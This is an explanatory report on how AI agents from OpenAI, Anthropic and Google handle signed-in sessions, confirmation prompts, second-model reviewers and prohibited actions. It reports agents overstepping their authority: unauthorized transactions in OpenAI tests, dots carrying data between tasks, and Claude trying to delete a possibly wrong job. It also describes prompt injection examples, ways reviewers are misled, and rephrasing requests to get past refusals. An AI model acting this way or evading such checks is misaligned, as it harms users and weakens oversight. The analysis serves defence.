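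One approval can therefore cover many tasks. Suppose a user signs ChatGPT in to an electricity supplier's website on Monday to compare tariffs. On Thursday, during another task, ChatGPT reads an email with a hidden instruction to copy the user's address and account number from the supplier's site into a form on another website. If the session is still active, ChatGPT doesn't need to log in again. By default, ChatGPT asks before each new site, but the supplier's site is no longer new, so it may not ask there.

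Other protections could still stop the attack. By default, ChatGPT should ask the user before it opens the attacker's website, and the model may recognise the instruction as malicious. If the instruction were to make a payment, ChatGPT should ask the user to confirm it. But the login no longer protects the account, because the user approved it three days earlier for a different purpose.

The website largely determines how long this exposure lasts. Banks often sign customers out after a few minutes of inactivity, while a shop may keep them signed in for weeks. Users may worry least about the accounts that stay open longest, even though a shop account can contain a home address, an order history and a stored card.

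1Password's time limits apply to its temporary copy of the login, not to the website's session. 1Password discards the password when Claude finishes a task, but the user's browser may still be signed in, so Claude could still have access to the account the next time it works there. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts: once Claude is signed in, its behaviour on the site depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

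When Claude or Gemini works in the user's own browser, hiding passwords from the agent and requiring fingerprint checks protect only the accounts that the user is signed out of when the agent starts.

Users can end a logged-in session in ChatGPT's cloud browser by clearing the cookies for one site or all sites in the settings. ChatGPT then has to ask for a new login. Removing a site from Google's list of permitted logins stops Gemini from signing in there with a saved password, but probably doesn't end a session that is already open. The same is likely true of disconnecting 1Password from Claude. In both cases, it is safer to sign out on the website too.

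## When does the agent stop to ask, and how reliably?

Once an agent has signed in to an account, a confirmation prompt is often the user's last chance to stop a mistake. How well it protects the user depends on whether it appears and what the user is asked to approve.

### Approving a plan, a site or an action

Suppose a user wants two nights in a Lisbon hotel for under €150 a night. The agent might show a plan before it starts, such as comparing three travel sites and booking the cheapest central room. It might ask before opening each site. Or it might fill in the booking form, then ask whether to book a specific room at €142 a night with no refund for cancellation. The user needs those details to decide sensibly, and the agent didn't have them when it wrote the plan.

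A plan is more useful for catching misunderstandings early, such as an agent looking in Lisbon, Ohio, instead of Lisbon, Portugal. Gemini in Chrome presents a plan before each task, and Google tells users to check that Gemini has understood the request, the page and their personal information before they click "Start Task". Even after the user approves the plan, Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them.

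The plan in the older version of Claude's side panel is stricter, because Claude must ask before departing from the approach it described, as well as before using an unlisted site. Anthropic also has Claude check with the user before downloading a file or entering sensitive information, even when Claude is following an approved plan.

Approving a site allows different things in different agents. In OpenAI's cloud browser, letting ChatGPT open a hotel's website doesn't let it book a room. Approval of a site and approval of an action are less clearly separated in the newer Cowork version of Claude's side panel. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". A user who chooses "Allow all for this website" when asked about one click also approves most of what Claude does on that site afterwards.

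When a user always allows actions on a site, Claude still asks before a few of them, including downloads. Anthropic's list of these exceptions doesn't include sending messages, so someone who always allows actions on a webmail site may have allowed Claude to send email without another prompt.

Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about whether Claude ever asks for permission in Skip mode, where the user skips approvals. It describes Claude as not pausing to ask in this mode, but elsewhere lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode. Relying on Claude to ask in Skip mode would be unwise.

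### What makes a prompt appear

Some prompts follow a fixed rule. Chrome asks the user before Gemini opens a site on Google's sensitive list or signs in with a saved password, and ordinary code can detect both events. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker wrote more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or hand the step to the user. For these, a model has to recognise that the next click will buy or send something, and it can get this wrong.

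Fixed rules are easier to apply to connected apps than to web pages. An email app can give the agent one command for reading messages and another for sending them, so code can check which command the model has chosen. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting that lets ChatGPT read information without asking but requires it to ask before changing anything. A looser setting approves low-risk actions automatically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* covers agents that companies set up for their staff. The default for any action that changes something in an app is "Always ask", although some apps also offer "Never ask".

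On a web page, opening a menu and paying an invoice are both clicks. Websites could make the difference clearer by offering agents labelled commands, or "site tools", which OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains. The user can check whether each tool reads information or makes changes. This only helps on sites that provide such tools and describe them accurately.

When ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the browser depends largely on the model's judgement, guided by a written policy. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to follow a confirmation policy in its standing instructions. Developers who build their own agents can adjust when the model asks, but OpenAI also trains it to follow a company-wide policy on high-risk actions.

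Claude's Manual mode probably requires less judgement at first, because if every action needs approval, code can hold each one until the user answers. Once the user has allowed a whole site, the system has to determine whether the text Claude is about to enter is sensitive, which would often be hard to do with code alone.

### Which actions need confirmation

OpenAI says that actions in its cloud browser need confirmation if they could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Its guide to site tools has a more specific list, and says the same confirmation requirements apply to other browser tasks in the desktop app. The table compares that list with Anthropic's and Google's rules as of August 2026.

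| Action | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | Asks | Prohibits it | May hand over the final step |
| Sending a message | Asks | Asks in Manual mode, but perhaps not on a site the user always allows | Aims to ask |
| Deleting or changing data | Asks before deleting | Prohibits permanent deletion | Aims to ask before modifying data |
| Giving a site personal information | Asks | Asks if the information may be sensitive | Aims to ask before submitting a form |
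| Changing permissions | Asks | Asks | Not on the list |
| Downloading a file | Not on the list | Asks, even on a site the user always allows | Not on the list |

Anthropic's safety guide differs from the table on permanent deletions, which it allows if Claude asks first.

Google's list is in some ways the broadest, since it also includes scheduling events and submitting web forms. Taken literally, the rule on forms would cover every search box, so Gemini presumably has to judge which forms to ask about. Google says Gemini "aims to ask" in these cases, which is weaker than a promise that it will.

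OpenAI has the most detailed rule on sensitive information. ChatGPT should explain what it would share, where the information would go and why, then ask for approval immediately before sending it. This applies even if the user has already approved the website or the task. If the Lisbon hotel asks for a passport number, for example, the user's approval of the booking shouldn't be enough to release it. Text on the hotel's page doesn't count as approval either. If one of the site's tools requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT should ask the user to verify the request.

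The user still has to check the details. In July, OpenAI advised users of the cloud browser to check the website, intended recipient, dates, price and proposed action before confirming. If the prompt were only "Continue?", the user would have to find all of this in the browser.

### How often ChatGPT agent asked

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it measured the agent's *recall*, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent asked first. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%. Two versions of its predecessor, Operator, scored 90.8% and 92.1%, so the new agent was no real improvement on this measure.

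A score of 91% sounds high, but one task may involve several actions that need confirmation. If a task has five, and the agent has a 91% chance of asking before each one independently of the others, the chance that it asks before all five is:

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62

The agent would therefore take at least one of the actions without asking in about 38% of such tasks.

The assumption that the agent skips each prompt independently is probably a poor one. An agent that misunderstands what the user has authorised may skip several prompts in one task but ask every time in a simpler one. If it always skipped either all five prompts or none, it would ask before all five actions in 91% of tasks. If it never skipped more than one prompt per task, the figure would be only 55%, because it would skip each of the five prompts in a different 9% of tasks. The test result alone can't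 show where in this range the agent fell.

OpenAI says the 91% figure is also too low, because a large fraction of the recorded failures were errors in the test rather than cases where the agent failed to ask. It didn't give a corrected score. If half of the failures were test errors, the true rate would be 95.5%, and the agent would ask before all five actions in about 79% of tasks, again assuming independence.

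The results for critical actions matter more than the general score, which counts a missed prompt before a trivial change the same as one before a serious change. Users mostly need protection from mistakes that they can't easily undo. ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (on a document in cloud storage, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. At a rate of 99.9%, it would ask before every action in about 99.5% of tasks with five such actions.

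A score of 100.0% doesn't prove that the agent will always ask. If it had asked before every one of 1,000 test payments, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. With fewer test payments, the rate could be even higher. OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might mistakenly share sensitive data, and it passed all eight. An agent that failed one such task in ten would still have a 43% chance of passing all eight.

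Recall also ignores unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user would soon stop reading the questions.

### Results from 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 asked before 94% of general actions that needed confirmation, 98% of high-stakes communications and 100% of financial transactions. These scores may not be comparable with those from July 2025, since OpenAI may have changed the test. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also scored 94% on general actions, so the models weren't improving much on this measure. At that rate, if the misses were independent, the agent would ask every time it should in about 73% of tasks with five such actions.

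The score for high-stakes communications was 98%, compared with 100% for GPT-5.4. The drop may be noise, but a 2% failure rate would matter to someone who uses the agent for important correspondence. If that rate applied independently to each message, the chance of at least one in ten going out without confirmation would be about 18%.

OpenAI published a different kind of test for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. It put its models in realistic workplace apps and gave them ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted harmful outcomes with and without the written confirmation policy that users' agents receive by default.

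| Model | Harmful outcomes, no policy | Harmful outcomes, with policy | Unauthorized transactions, no policy | Unauthorized transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it, which suggests that training now achieves much of what the policy did. The policy still reduced Astra's unauthorized transactions, but it did not clearly affect data leaks. Astra's leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

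The 4.3% rate of unauthorized transactions is compatible with the perfect scores on financial confirmations because the tests differed. OpenAI designed the newer test to confuse the agent, and it measured what went wrong rather than whether the agent asked. An agent might always ask before what it recognises as a new payment, yet misread a colleague's message as the user's approval of an invoice. The 4.3% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it shows that a model can do almost perfectly on simple payment prompts and still spend money without permission when the situation is unclear.

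Newer models may also ask more questions in general. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and that it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. These questions aren't necessarily requests for approval. An agent can ask which of two hotels the user prefers, then book it without asking for approval.

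### Watch mode

OpenAI had another protection, watch mode, for cases in which ChatGPT agent should have asked but didn't. Watch mode turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent then paused if the user became inactive or left the ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI also counted watch mode among its defences against prompt injection and misuse.

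Watch mode required the user to stay in the conversation, follow what the agent was doing and step in if something looked wrong, but it didn't ask them to approve anything. A sensitive context triggered it, rather than a particular action, so it gave some protection even when the model failed to recognise a risky click. But software can detect whether a user is active more easily than whether they are paying attention. Even an attentive user might not have time to react between the agent finishing an email and clicking "Send".

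Watch mode also removed much of the benefit of delegating a task. A user who asked the agent to sort through a year of bank statements had to watch it do so. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, users could schedule tasks to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. With watch mode, a bank account check scheduled for six in the morning would presumably have had to wait until the user was awake and watching.

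The two OpenAI products most clearly associated with watch mode are gone. By September 2026, OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT agent was no longer available, although the older text below the notice still described watch mode. Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, had a similar protection. In June, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* said that the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9 as the date Atlas was scheduled to stop working.

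OpenAI probably didn't keep watch mode in the cloud browser. Its guide, as of late November, doesn't mention the feature, and cloud browser tasks can continue without the user. One suggested task is reconciling invoices and updating accounting records, the kind of signed-in financial work that watch mode would have interrupted. The Chrome extension or the desktop app's built-in browser could still have a version of it, since the user is more likely to be at the screen there. OpenAI said at the launch of ChatGPT agent that it might revisit watch mode as its other protections developed, which left open the possibility of dropping it.

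### Asking a user who has left

The cloud browser pauses when it needs information, a login or confirmation, but otherwise the user doesn't have to be present. This is much more convenient than watch mode, but it relies more on the agent to ask at the right time. If the agent doesn't ask for confirmation when it should, nobody may be watching the page.

When the agent asks a question, the user may see it hours later on a phone, with little memory of the task. If the agent was booking a hotel room, the room may be gone by then. Carrying on without an answer would avoid the delay but defeat the purpose of asking. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, reports that the now-discontinued agent could in some cases proceed if the user didn't respond to a request for feedback, but that certain tasks, such as checking out the items in a cart, required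 the user's input.

The problem is greater for dots, which can begin work without a new request. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and ranked it higher among the model's instructions than the equivalent policy in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's changes to this policy after early tests also worked in some situations where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

A dot also has to notice when an earlier approval no longer applies. In 49 test tasks, OpenAI changed the circumstances partway through, for example by withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit. They had more trouble tracking permissions across a series of related tasks, where the limits often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI found that dots moderately exceeded their authority without stopping to ask, for example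 by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the breaches was severe.

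## Can a second model approve actions in the user's place?

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. People who see a long run of harmless prompts tend to start accepting them without reading them, which Anthropic and others call approval fatigue. An agent that asks more often may therefore get less real supervision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now have a second model review an agent's actions, and in some settings this review replaces the user's approval.

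### How carefully do people read prompts?

The evidence here comes from coding agents, which ask for permission to run commands and edit files rather than to click on websites. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97%. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the coding tool Cursor, complain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

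Most of the commands are probably safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the model that reviews requests in OpenAI's Codex approves 99.1% of them, a higher share than Claude Code's users do.

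Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

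The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even at the start, testers missed about five in every six dangerous commands. Many of them presumably never read the prompts or couldn't tell that the command was dangerous, and asking less often would not have helped the second group. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own files.

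How far this applies to browser agents is uncertain. A prompt like "Book this room for €142, no refund" is much easier to understand than a line of code. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks mainly about new sites and consequential actions, so its users should see fewer prompts. Claude in Chrome's Manual mode is closer to a coding agent because it asks before every action, and fatigue probably sets in fastest there.

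### How users get rid of prompts

Many users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code in early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported, and the share passes 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users. They may still be supervising, but by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong rather than approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as it appears in The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval is the default, so part of the rise in sessions without it may come from users taking time to change their settings.

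Some of those settings remove far more protection than users may realise. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found the same Python rule among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff.

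Browser agents offer similar shortcuts, such as an option to always allow Claude to act on a site. An automatic check should therefore be compared with what users do, as well as with what a careful user would do. Anthropic says its check is a substantial improvement for someone who was skipping all approvals, but arguably worse for someone who was reading every prompt.

### Google's User Alignment Critic

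Google's check adds to the user's confirmation rather than replacing it. In the design Parker described in December 2025, one Gemini model reads the web pages and plans the next action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether that action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the unfiltered page. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another approach. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

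In the T-shirt example, Origin Sets wouldn't stop a malicious review from getting the agent to post the user's home address as a comment on the shop's own page. The Critic, which never reads the review, would compare the proposed comment with the request for a T-shirt and should reject it.

If the review instead persuades the agent to order ten shirts, the manipulation is harder for the Critic to detect. Each click on "Add to cart" looks like a reasonable step towards buying a T-shirt, so the Critic might approve all ten unless the metadata includes what is already in the cart.

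Parker acknowledged that the Critic has less context, but argued that it has a simpler job, since it only has to approve or reject. That seems right when an action is plainly unrelated to the task, but less convincing when the user asked for the action and the problem is on the page. If a Lisbon hotel adds a cleaning fee at the last step that raises the price from €142 to €165 a night, "click Confirm booking" still matches the request. The user would need to notice the new price, which is a good reason for Google to keep asking the user before purchases.

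Google also runs a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, on every page the agent reads. It checks for prompt injections while the main model is planning and can stop actions based on text that it classifies as an attack. Unlike the Critic, it has to read the hostile text. Parker gave no miss rate or false alarm rate for either model.

### Auto and Skip modes in Claude

In Claude in Chrome's Auto mode, the default in the Cowork side panel, an automatic check takes over most of the user's approvals. It reviews each action for problems such as data leaks and prompt injection. When it blocks something, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking for permission at each step, according to Anthropic. The extra checking uses more of the user's usage allowance.

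Skip mode removes both the check and the prompts. Anthropic recommends it only when the user completely trusts every action, file and app involved in the task, a condition that is hard to meet on the open web.

Anthropic has explained the mechanism in more detail for Claude Code. The browser version may well work similarly, but the details and figures that follow are for the coding agent. Its checking model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not the files and pages Claude has read or Claude's explanations of its actions. Anthropic leaves out the files and pages to keep hostile instructions away from the checker. It leaves out the explanations because they might lead the checker to a bad decision, for example if Claude wrote that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

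Anthropic also tried giving the checker other combinations of inputs. Adding Claude's explanations and the material Claude had read made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The checker missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

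In one incident Anthropic cites, a user told Claude to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. Claude picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague. The check is meant to block this, because the user never identified that job. A browser agent could make the same mistake with two similar hotel bookings.

Anthropic made Auto the default in Claude Code for most subscribers in August 2026. On October 22, it announced that Auto would also become the default in most Claude apps the next week, for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

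### OpenAI's reviewer and the check on dots

Auto-review, the equivalent in Codex, covers requests that would otherwise wait for the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include opening a new website in the browser, but the user still has to give Codex permission to operate a desktop app. Codex runs its routine work in a sandbox without review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and 720 that would have gone to the user under manual approval went to the reviewer instead. The reviewer rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of them and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

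OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic does. The reviewer receives the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts as long as it doesn't change anything. It could therefore check which job belonged to the user. But an attacker's text may also reach the reviewer.

| Check | What the checking model receives | What it doesn't receive | After repeated blocks |
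|---|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic (Gemini in Chrome) | Metadata about the action | Unfiltered web content | The agent can return control to the user |
| Auto mode (Claude Code) | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Files, pages and the agent's explanations | The user approves actions manually |
| Auto-review (Codex) | Messages, actions, their results and the agent's visible updates | The agent's hidden reasoning | Codex stops the current turn |

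A Codex user can override a rejection once, and only for that exact action. The request then goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of rejection.

Dots need a check of this kind more than Codex does because they keep working between conversations. OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts, and also lets users set their preferences through Custom Rules. Users choose what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It reads the shop's price-match policy on its own, but starts the refund request only after the user approves.

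Users can write rules only for situations they have thought of, such as emails to their boss. A checking model can also respond to situations nobody foresaw, but it has to guess what the user would have wanted.

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their coding agents. A miss is a dangerous action that the check allows.

| Check | What the company tested | Misses |
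|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
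| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

These figures don't show which company has the better check, because the tests differ. The 17% is the most realistic result because it comes from things Claude actually tried to do, but it reflects only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% for Codex is somewhat flattering because it covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as destructive deletions, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They say the reviewer allowed most of those actions because it didn't consider the harm serious enough, a judgment the researchers often shared.

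False alarms are rarer. In March, Claude Code's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. If each action independently had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task with 100 checked actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. This is tolerable because a false alarm usually leads to one retry rather than the failure of the whole task.

Anthropic's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage nearly eliminated these false alarms but raised the miss rate to 17%. A provider could choose a different balance for an agent that sends email or manages someone's accounts, where fewer misses may justify a few more interruptions.

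Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the result of the experiment with the testers but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

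The closest thing to a browser test is an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which gave both coding agents the same browser tools. Auto-review cut the success rate of prompt injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The newest Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so it had little left to catch. Trajectory Labs didn't test the protections in either company's Chrome extension, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

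### Whether the checker repeats the agent's mistakes

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. But Google built its Critic with Gemini, OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent, and Anthropic's check ran on a Claude model. Models from the same family share much of their training and may misread the same sentence in the same way.

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where its checker wrongly let an action through, the checker had recognised that the action was dangerous but mistakenly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. An agent that oversteps its instructions often makes the same mistake, so the check is weak in one of the places where it is most needed. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

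People can't necessarily fill this gap. The figures from the experiment with testers imply that the automatic check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Distracted users add almost nothing to the automatic check, though careful ones would surely do better.

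A checker that never sees hostile text can still approve a harmful action, because the agent has read that text and an attacker who controls the agent may get it to propose an action that looks like part of the task. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

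### Who decides what is too risky

When users approve actions themselves, each applies their own standard. One person may be happy for an agent to share a draft by public link, while another would object. An automatic check starts from the provider's standard. Claude Code comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, and by default it trusts only the project the user is working on. In its August version, the check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

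Programmers can take back some of this control. Claude Code's users can add their own rules, and OpenAI publishes the policy that its Codex reviewer follows and lets users and companies change it. Someone who books a hotel through a side panel in Chrome is much less likely to write a security policy, so the provider's default largely determines which actions the reviewing model approves.

The provider also has commercial reasons to prefer fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This incentive doesn't mean its rules are too lax, and a check that blocked too much would drive people to Skip mode. But an email that the check wrongly allows goes out under the user's name.

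Even with the check on, Anthropic tells Claude Code users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also suggests that Claude in Chrome users stay close or return to Manual mode when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. People may pay more attention when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users surely reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that they will read a question and say no.

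## Which actions are switched off altogether?

Providers rule out some actions completely, in addition to using confirmation prompts and automatic checks, which can still let an action go ahead. To rule out an action, they either leave the ability out of the software (a disabled action) or train the model to refuse. Help pages may use "cannot" for both, although a trained refusal sometimes fails.

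### Abilities that OpenAI left out

The agent in Atlas, OpenAI's now-discontinued web browser, could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access the file system or other apps on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI still listed all of these limits in June 2026.

OpenAI didn't explain how it enforced these restrictions, but it probably did so in software. Downloading a file and installing an extension are separate browser functions, and OpenAI made the browser, so it could withhold them from the agent while leaving them available to the user. An agent with no download function can't save an infected file, even if text on a web page persuades it to try. Extensions are a more lasting danger, because many can read every page the user opens and they stay installed after the task ends.

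Disabling an action blocks one route to a harm but may leave others open. For example, the Atlas agent couldn't open a tax return saved on the user's laptop, but it could use websites where the user was signed in, which might include an online drive with a copy. To block that route too, the user had to choose logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored existing cookies and didn't log in to any account without specific approval.

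When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it limited the agent's terminal to GET requests for images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government statistics. A GET request retrieves data from a server, whereas other types of request are designed to submit data, such as a completed form. The restriction made it much harder for a malicious script to send the user's files to a stranger. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and said at the time that it might revisit both decisions.

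### Which of these limits remain

Most of these limits seem to have ended with the products they belonged to. OpenAI directed Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app, whose built-in browser could already download files in July 2026, though OpenAI says ChatGPT may ask before saving one. The browser also supports extensions, but ChatGPT may not be able to install them by itself. OpenAI's guide to the browser doesn't mention running code in a web page, so that restriction may still apply.

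The barrier around other apps and files has gone furthest, now that ChatGPT has a plugin for desktop apps and a full access setting.

The terminal restriction may be gone too, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one summary of one test. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), which covers a programmer's test in August, reports open internet access in the product that replaced ChatGPT agent. If that includes the environment where ChatGPT runs code, the old limit no longer applies.

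According to OpenAI, Codex can now use saved memories when it works in Chrome if the user has Memories turned on. This partly brings back the prompt injection risk that led OpenAI to disable memory in 2025.

The shortest-lived limit of all was the cloud browser's inability to sign in to websites, which lasted only from July to August 2026.

OpenAI had good reasons to restore these abilities, since an agent has to download an invoice to file it and open a spreadsheet to update it. But the changes also show that providers can lift these restrictions. A disabled action is blocked every time until an update restores it, and the user may not notice the update.

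### What an 89% refusal rate means

ChatGPT agent's other bans depended on training. OpenAI trained it not to gamble, buy regulated goods, transfer money between accounts or look up personal data that people expect to stay private. In tests, the agent refused 97.0% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, and 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy.

It did worse on high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, refusing 89.0% of them. Operator had refused 92% when using GPT-4o and 98% when using o3. The new agent therefore failed to refuse 11% of requests, more than five times as many as the o3 version. OpenAI didn't explain the drop. The choice of test may account for some of the variation, since OpenAI had reported 94% for Operator on a similar set of tasks in January 2025.

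Someone who wants the agent to break the rule can simply ask again. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the refusal, the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed is:

1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 0.44

For an agent that refuses 98% of the time, the figure is about 10%. The attempts aren't really independent, because a model that recognises a bank transfer in one wording will often recognise it in another, but a persistent user can learn which wordings work. Repeating a request to the Atlas agent to download a file should have made no difference.

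Even if the agent didn't refuse a transfer, other safeguards could still have prevented it. The agent needed access to the user's bank account, and watch mode should have paused it there if the user left. In OpenAI's test, it also prompted the user for confirmation before every financial transaction. A user who requested a transfer without knowing about the ban would probably have had another chance to reconsider.

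A ban that scores 89% usefully protects against a casual mistake, but a company couldn't truthfully tell its auditors that the agent can't move money. Even a perfect score wouldn't justify that claim, as OpenAI warned when it launched Operator.

OpenAI has since come to rely more on asking the user for confirmation than on refusing, as with payments in the cloud browser. This makes it more important that the model asks every time, and newer models haven't always done so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models asked before 98% of financial transactions, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5.

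The agent presumably still refuses some actions, but OpenAI doesn't list them in its guide to the cloud browser, so users may discover them only when a task stops.

### Anthropic's prohibited list

Anthropic does publish a list. In its permissions guide for Claude in Chrome, as of August 2026, Anthropic prohibits the following "regardless of permissions":

- making purchases or other financial transactions
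- executing trades or investment transactions
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or ID data
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- permanently deleting things, including emails, files and messages
- modifying system files
- giving investment or financial advice
- completing instructions from emails or web content

Anthropic's other documents describe several of these actions differently. The table compares the permissions guide with three of them, all from November 2026: the safety guide for the same extension, the product page *Claude in Chrome*, and *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a guide to the feature that operates desktop apps.

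| Action | Permissions guide | Safety guide | Product page | Computer-use guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and transfers | Prohibited | Not on the prohibited list | Wait for the user | Trained to avoid transferring funds |
| Trades | Prohibited | Prohibited | Financial actions wait for the user | Trained to avoid |
| Deletion | Prohibited if permanent | Not on the prohibited list | Waits for the user if it can't be undone | Trained to avoid deleting files |
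| Entering sensitive data | Needs permission, but card and ID data prohibited | Prohibited | Not mentioned | Trained to avoid |
| Creating accounts | Prohibited | Not on the prohibited list | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

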